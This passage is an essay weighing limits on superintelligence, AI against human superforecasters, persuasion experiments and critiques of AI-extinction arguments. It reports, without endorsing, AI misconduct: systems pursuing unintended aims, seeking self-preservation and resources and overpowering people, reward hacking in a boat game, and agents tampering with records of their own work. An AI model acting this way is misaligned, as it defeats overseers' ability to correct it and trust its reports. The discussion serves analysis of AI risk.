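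Sharing experience could be the biggest advantage. If 10,000 robots each practise a task for a day and combine the changes to their weights, every robot could end the day with about 27 years of practice. The benefit would be smaller if they all practised the same thing. Records of someone else's actions are also less useful than one's own experience, because they may leave out the reasons for those actions, such as what a driver saw before she braked.

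### The abstraction barrier

Most AI models learn from human writing, which might keep them near the human level even if their hardware doesn't limit them. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts such as force, because a being that experiences the world must first turn it into symbols. If he is right, current models can recombine human concepts very quickly but never add to them.

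Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to what scientists knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but the model would also lack the evidence. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and nobody could have worked that out from older books. A human scholar in 1650 wouldn't have discovered relativity either. The discovery took more than two centuries and measurements by a great many people. The example shows that existing text isn't enough for physics, but it doesn't rule out that a machine with its own instruments could form new concepts.

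Lerchner's barrier would apply only to individual models. Genewein and colleagues accept that large groups of such models might still far exceed human ability, and that systems which learn by interacting with the world might get past the barrier.

### Energy, complexity and chaos

Some limits apply to every possible machine. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

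kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts to do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. That is 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, or roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Even if each operation has to erase a hundred bits, engineers could in principle make chips more than a million times as efficient.

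The speed of light limits how large a fast system can be. Light takes a millionth of a second to cross a 300-metre building, and in that time a processor running at a billion steps a second completes a thousand steps. A very large system therefore has to work more like an organisation than a single brain.

Many problems will also remain intractable. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Genewein and colleagues point out that for this kind of reason even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, though existing programs already beat every human player without perfect play.

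Good approximations aren't always available, though. For example, SAT is the problem of meeting every condition on a list. If each condition involves three different variables, choosing true or false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result on every list, even when all the conditions can be satisfied. Such exact results are rare. For many practical problems, we can find out how good an approximation can be only by looking for one.

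Chaos limits prediction much more severely. If small errors double every d days, a forecast remains useful for about

d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error in the first measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. With errors that double daily, measuring a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely gains only 20. The real atmosphere may be worse. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow so fast that no improvement in measurement could extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks. Averages are much easier to predict, and anyone can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January.

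### Waiting for the results

Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. To find out whether a drug helps people survive for five years, researchers have to wait five years. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but only up to a point. Testing a million possible explanations one at a time would take about half a million experiments on average. An experiment with two equally likely results can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so even the best experimenter would need about 20. If each experiment takes a year and its design depends on the previous result, finding the answer will still take 20 years.

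Simulations can replace some experiments and will become faster as computers do. But Genewein and colleagues write that some systems, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies, may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. Building things also takes time, which would slow any AI research that depends on new hardware.

Genewein and colleagues warn that we can't tell from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. How far a machine could exceed human ability depends on the task.

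### Are people already near the limit?

In some tasks, people are already close to the best possible performance. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of serious games of draughts between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no machine could have beaten Tinsley unless he made a mistake.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think machines have little room to surpass people at many important tasks. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that computers beat people so easily at chess because it rewards very fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own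 interests. They think most of the remaining error in both areas is unavoidable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject comparing machines with unaided people, because humans have always extended their abilities with tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. But they accept that in chess a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. If the same became true of engineering or medicine, people with AI would do as well as the AI alone, but the people would contribute nothing.

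In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's position, describing it as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". This isn't quite fair, because they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is unusually easy to test.

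Contests often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and someone gives it probability q, their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the error that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent expects 0.22. So large differences in skill can produce small differences in score, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has reached the limit.

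The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read one newspaper may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, while someone who has read every local poll may be nearly certain of the result. A system that can gather more information can push p closer to 0 or 1 and reduce error that seemed unavoidable. This weakens the case for a fixed ceiling, since machines are good at reading quickly and remembering everything.

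### Forecasting contests

ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

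Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term.

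Another difficulty is that the forecasters could see an earlier market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* what someone would score by just repeating that price. The scores below are on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" earns 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
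| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it, though the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest. People and machines may have similar scores partly because they started from the same price, so the similarity is weak evidence that both have reached a ceiling.

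In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions during the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points.

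*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction hasn't been falsified yet. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't pull meaningfully ahead of strong human teams, and in this contest it has only caught up with them. If there is a ceiling, the bots' scores should now level off. They changed little between spring and summer, but two seasons are too few to tell a ceiling from a pause.

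There are some signs that AI forecasters can still improve. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they still have faults that look easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But founders whose systems lost money had less reason to mention it, and a trader can profit by reacting to news faster than others, without better judgment.

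### Persuasion

In many persuasion experiments, people give up very little by agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor mention tests in which participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or give a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity voluntarily. Success in such tests is poor evidence that a machine could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while a persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders also had a financial incentive to succeed, but the model was more persuasive whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less. In another 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate briefly against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had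 personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater about 64 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

These results show that models can be better than ordinary people at changing minds. But the quiz takers lost money because they believed something false about the answer, not because anyone had persuaded them to ignore their own interests. The human persuaders also weren't professionals, so the experiments don't show whether a model would be better than a skilled fraudster at getting someone's savings.

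### Where there is room

How far a machine can go beyond the best people depends mainly on what holds those people back.

| Task | What limits the best people | Room above them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Time, memory and the number of ideas they can try | Large, as the recent proofs suggest |
| Go | How far ahead they can read | Large, and machines already use much of it |
| Draughts | Occasional mistakes | Very little |
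| Choosing possible drugs to test | Knowledge and the number of options | Probably large |
| Proving that a drug is safe for ten years | The ten years | Almost none in speed |
| Forecasting a particular day's weather two months ahead | Chaos | Almost none |
| Forecasting elections | A mixture of missing information and chance | Unknown |
| Persuading people against their interests | Other people's resistance | Unknown |
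| Running a company or a government | All of these to some degree | Unknown |

A small advantage can still matter if someone can use it often enough. In European roulette, the casino's edge on an even-money bet is only 2.7 percent, but after 10,000 equal bets the casino has a more than 99 percent chance of being ahead. A machine slightly better than other traders at predicting prices could profit in the same way, at least until its own trades moved the prices. Speed matters even without better accuracy. De Neufville says an AI system can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, so someone who once had time for a careful forecast on only one question could now have one on hundreds.

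## Do fears of catastrophe rest on unfounded assumptions?

A machine could be far better than people at many tasks without endangering anyone. To get from superhuman ability to human extinction, a pessimist needs several more premises. A typical argument runs like this:

1. Companies can build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. They will do so soon.
3. The systems will pursue aims that nobody intended.
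4. People will fail to stop them.
5. The result will be a catastrophe, at worst the end of humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strongest version of these fears in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose what aims the systems end up with. Evolution favored ancestors of ours who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have aims just as far from what its makers wanted, to take the energy and materials that people live on, and to win any fight over them. They claim to know what would follow if somebody built one, but not when that will happen, so showing that superintelligence isn't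 near doesn't refute them.

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains why unintended aims might be dangerous. It is hard to specify an objective correctly, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine with almost any objective also has a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. The report calls these "logical necessities", which is too strong. A machine that has to add two numbers and stop has little use for more resources, but one with a large, open-ended task might need them.

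Chan and colleagues are much more cautious. They write that loss of control "could potentially" lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction, but they also list reasons it might not. AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond, and it could speed up safety research. One danger they describe doesn't depend on the third premise. If a government had AI systems that did exactly what it wanted and could out-think everyone else's, courts and rival states might no longer be able to restrain it.

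The feasibility arguments challenge the first two premises. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can build such systems, and Hattiangadi and her co-authors deny that anyone will do so soon. If either premise is false, a catastrophe of this kind won't happen soon. But these arguments have no bearing on what a very capable system would aim at or whether people could stop it.

### From "no one knows how" to "vanishingly slim"

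Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that the risk is tiny because there is no known way to build AGI. They first call the claim that AI models are on the verge of AGI "highly uncertain", because unforeseen bottlenecks could turn up anywhere. A few paragraphs later they call it "pure speculation" and conclude that any rational estimate of the risk is "vanishingly slim". But a claim can be uncertain without being improbable. If nobody knows whether there is a bottleneck, that is a reason to avoid estimates near zero as well as those near 100 percent.

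A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first two premises. Suppose we want the risk of catastrophe by 2040:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(bad aims) × P(not stopped) × P(catastrophic result)

Here "built" means someone builds such a system in time, and each later probability assumes that everything before it has happened. To use invented figures, a moderate might put the last three at 30, 40 and 50 percent, which multiply to 6 percent. A pessimist might choose 90, 90 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent.

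| Chance that someone builds such a system by 2040 | Risk, using the moderate's other figures | Risk, using the pessimist's other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 62% |

Even the lowest result, 0.06 percent, is hard to call vanishingly small. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and if each had a 0.06 percent chance of crashing, about 60 would crash daily. The moderate's risk would fall below one in a million only if the chance that anyone builds such a system were below one in 60,000.

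A proof that such a machine is impossible would justify even the 1 percent, as would a well-established law of physics that the machine would break. A long stall might too, if researchers tried many different methods with growing budgets and their systems stopped improving. But none of the proposed proofs works, and AI has been improving faster.

The lack of a known method is much weaker evidence, as Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power showed. In 2000 nobody knew how to solve any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, a rate of about 0.65 percent per problem per year, or 6 percent over a decade. Then proofs of two more appeared within three months. AGI may be much harder than a mathematics problem, so 6 percent isn't an estimate for it. But if all we know about a problem is that many capable people are working on it and nobody knows how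 to solve it, one in 60,000 is far too low a chance to give them of succeeding.

The six could make a better argument that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something unprecedented, and that the published forecasts rest on a few years of data from companies with an interest in the result. That would justify a lower figure than Yudkowsky's, but not a minuscule one.

### Mueller's three fallacies

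Mueller disputes more of the argument than the six do, and he finds three fallacies in it. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, presents his paper as the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of AGI.

He calls the first assumption "generality", the idea that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general. But the danger doesn't depend on limitless generality. A system that was very good at hacking, biology and persuasion, and poor at everything else, could still do enormous damage.

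The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human goals, desires and an urge to survive. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* gives Mueller's example of a boat-racing video game in which an AI system learned to go in circles because that scored more points than winning the race. This is reward hacking, like the Roomba's, and Mueller says programmers can correct the faulty rewards that cause it.

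People who worry about unintended aims can agree with Mueller's description, since their argument doesn't need machines to have desires. Correcting the boat was easy because its programmers could see it going in circles and fully controlled the program. Correcting a system that hid what it was doing would be harder, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Mueller can fairly point out that people have so far regained control after the known incidents, but those systems were weaker than the ones in the pessimists' argument.

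The third fallacy he identifies is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. This is his best point, because a data centre needs electricity, spare parts and people to maintain it. A machine that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. To keep running without people, it would need robots that could run power stations and chip factories. Building those would take years, which would give people a chance to notice.

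An AI's need for people gives less protection against disasters short of extinction. Software can pay people to do things, or deceive them into doing them. Chan and colleagues also point out that a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A machine or a terrorist wouldn't need much physical power to cause a disaster by releasing a virus.

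Mueller prefers specific laws to a general law about AI, with drug regulators overseeing medical AI and copyright law covering the use of data. This makes sense for products on sale, but it helps less with an accident inside a laboratory, such as the one at OpenAI, where the models were still being tested and belonged to no particular sector.

### A story the industry tells?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says that arguing about percentages concedes too much, and that the real counter-argument is about "the framing". He asks why Jacob Coxon's resignation caused such a panic when the claims were years old, and answers that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and journalists assume that the people who make the technology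 must know best.

Building AI doesn't make someone an authority on its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an expert on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Cantrill (2026) argues in *Fool's Expertise* that Hinton went wrong by not asking what radiologists do all day, which includes much more than interpreting images. A forecast of extinction also depends on things outside computer science, such as how governments and armies would respond.

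But Ball's account of where the fear comes from is incomplete. AAAI quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951, before there was an AI industry, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. AAAI also doubts that companies gain much from a story in which their product ends humanity. The story may help them somewhat, since investors like to hear that a technology is immensely powerful, but it has also brought demands for a ban.

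The story could be true even if the industry had invented it. A government deciding whether to restrict AI research needs some idea of how likely a disaster is, which criticism of the framing doesn't provide. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make more practical use of the framing argument by urging regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society, because any future disaster would have to start there.

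### Direction and speed

Williams thinks the best sceptical objections count only against the speed and scale of the change believers predict, not its direction. Believers expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, far surpass the most capable people soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly.

He considers such scepticism "responsible" because it takes account of what AI can already do. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss language models as fancy auto-complete or confidently predict that progress is about to stop.

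One of his general reasons for doubt is that "crazy things rarely happen", so a claim about the largest and fastest change in history needs unusually good evidence. This is a sensible place to start, but how crazy a prediction sounds depends on how it is described. For example, "Machines will take over AI research by 2028" sounds much wilder than "A trend that began in 2019 will continue for two more years", though both could describe the same events.

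The speed of progress, not just its direction, matters a great deal for the risk, because slower progress gives researchers longer to find out what their systems are aiming at and governments longer to prepare. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that it causes such a catastrophe by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10 percent.

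The experts think slower progress would make us about five times safer, but would still leave a one-in-fifty chance of a disaster on a scale no living person has seen. Williams similarly concludes that because sceptics can't rule out that the believers are right, this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

But a forecast that is right only about direction is of little use. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He may yet prove right about the direction, but anyone who planned for 1985 on his advice would have been badly misled.

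### Who has predicted better?

Believers have repeated Simon's mistake. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and lists four as misses, including Musk's. The other three are Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei of Anthropic's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most attention-getting predictions, so its results are little guide to the accuracy of careful forecasters.

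Some forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would remain true, in a sense, even if it came in 2060. Other forecasts were wrong only about timing. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, so Amodei's forecast about AI-written code may have been a year or two early for companies like his own.

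The only forecast on the site that has come true is AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, experts gave this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

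More recent forecasts have also been too low. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81 percent and the least optimistic quarter at 30 percent. AI did so the next year. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

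Sceptics have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, while believers have tended to overestimate how quickly it would change hospitals and offices. A catastrophe would require AI to be very capable and also to have real effects on the world.

We can't tell from any of this whom to trust about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is some support for extrapolating, at least over a few years.

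### What experts expect

Sceptics often cite a survey for the 2025 AAAI report. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to Fortune, the question was about "scaling up current approaches", which is broader than scaling up large language models.

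Either way, the researchers were answering a question about known methods, so someone could agree with the 76 percent and still expect a new method next year. The chapter on robots in the same report says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines with bodies that perform at or above human level. The survey also came before the Olympiad gold medal and the proofs of 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

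*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked directly about dates and used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier.

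Multiplying 80 percent by one quarter gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, close to the middle row of the invented table. The survey ended in May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's study of Anthropic, so the same people might give earlier dates now. But expert opinion on this has been oddly stable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey, whose first results appeared in 2014, in which experts saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050.

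Estimates of extinction risk vary much more. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Yann LeCun puts the risk below that of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist.

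These numbers are opinions, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, warns in its *FAQ* that answers change with seemingly unimportant choices of wording. LeCun's figure is also an opinion. Astronomers can justify a tiny probability for a large asteroid impact because they have counted craters and tracked the orbits of most large asteroids. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence that would justify an estimate as low.

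### Harms that need no general intelligence

Some strong critics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction accept that it could kill a great many people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI purely hypothetical, but says "massive death" from the misuse of ordinary AI is a real possibility.

AAAI's report mentions a system that scientists had built to avoid toxic molecules. Flipping one sign in it made it generate highly toxic ones instead. The system had no knowledge outside chemistry and no aims of its own. Somebody would still have had to make the substances, which is often harder than designing them. The report also mentions autonomous weapons already in use in war, and romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a video call.

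The energy use that worries Hattiangadi and colleagues doesn't depend on AGI either. They cite a forecast that AI's energy demand will reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, and expect fossil fuels to supply most of the increase. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport agrees with them that the leading companies can't build superintelligence, but says the attempt can do harm even if it fails.

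The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of a disaster smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A badly tested program running a power grid could cause such a disaster without having any kind of intelligence that Mueller or Hattiangadi would dispute.

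Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, though AI is only one of the causes. The experts expect losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.
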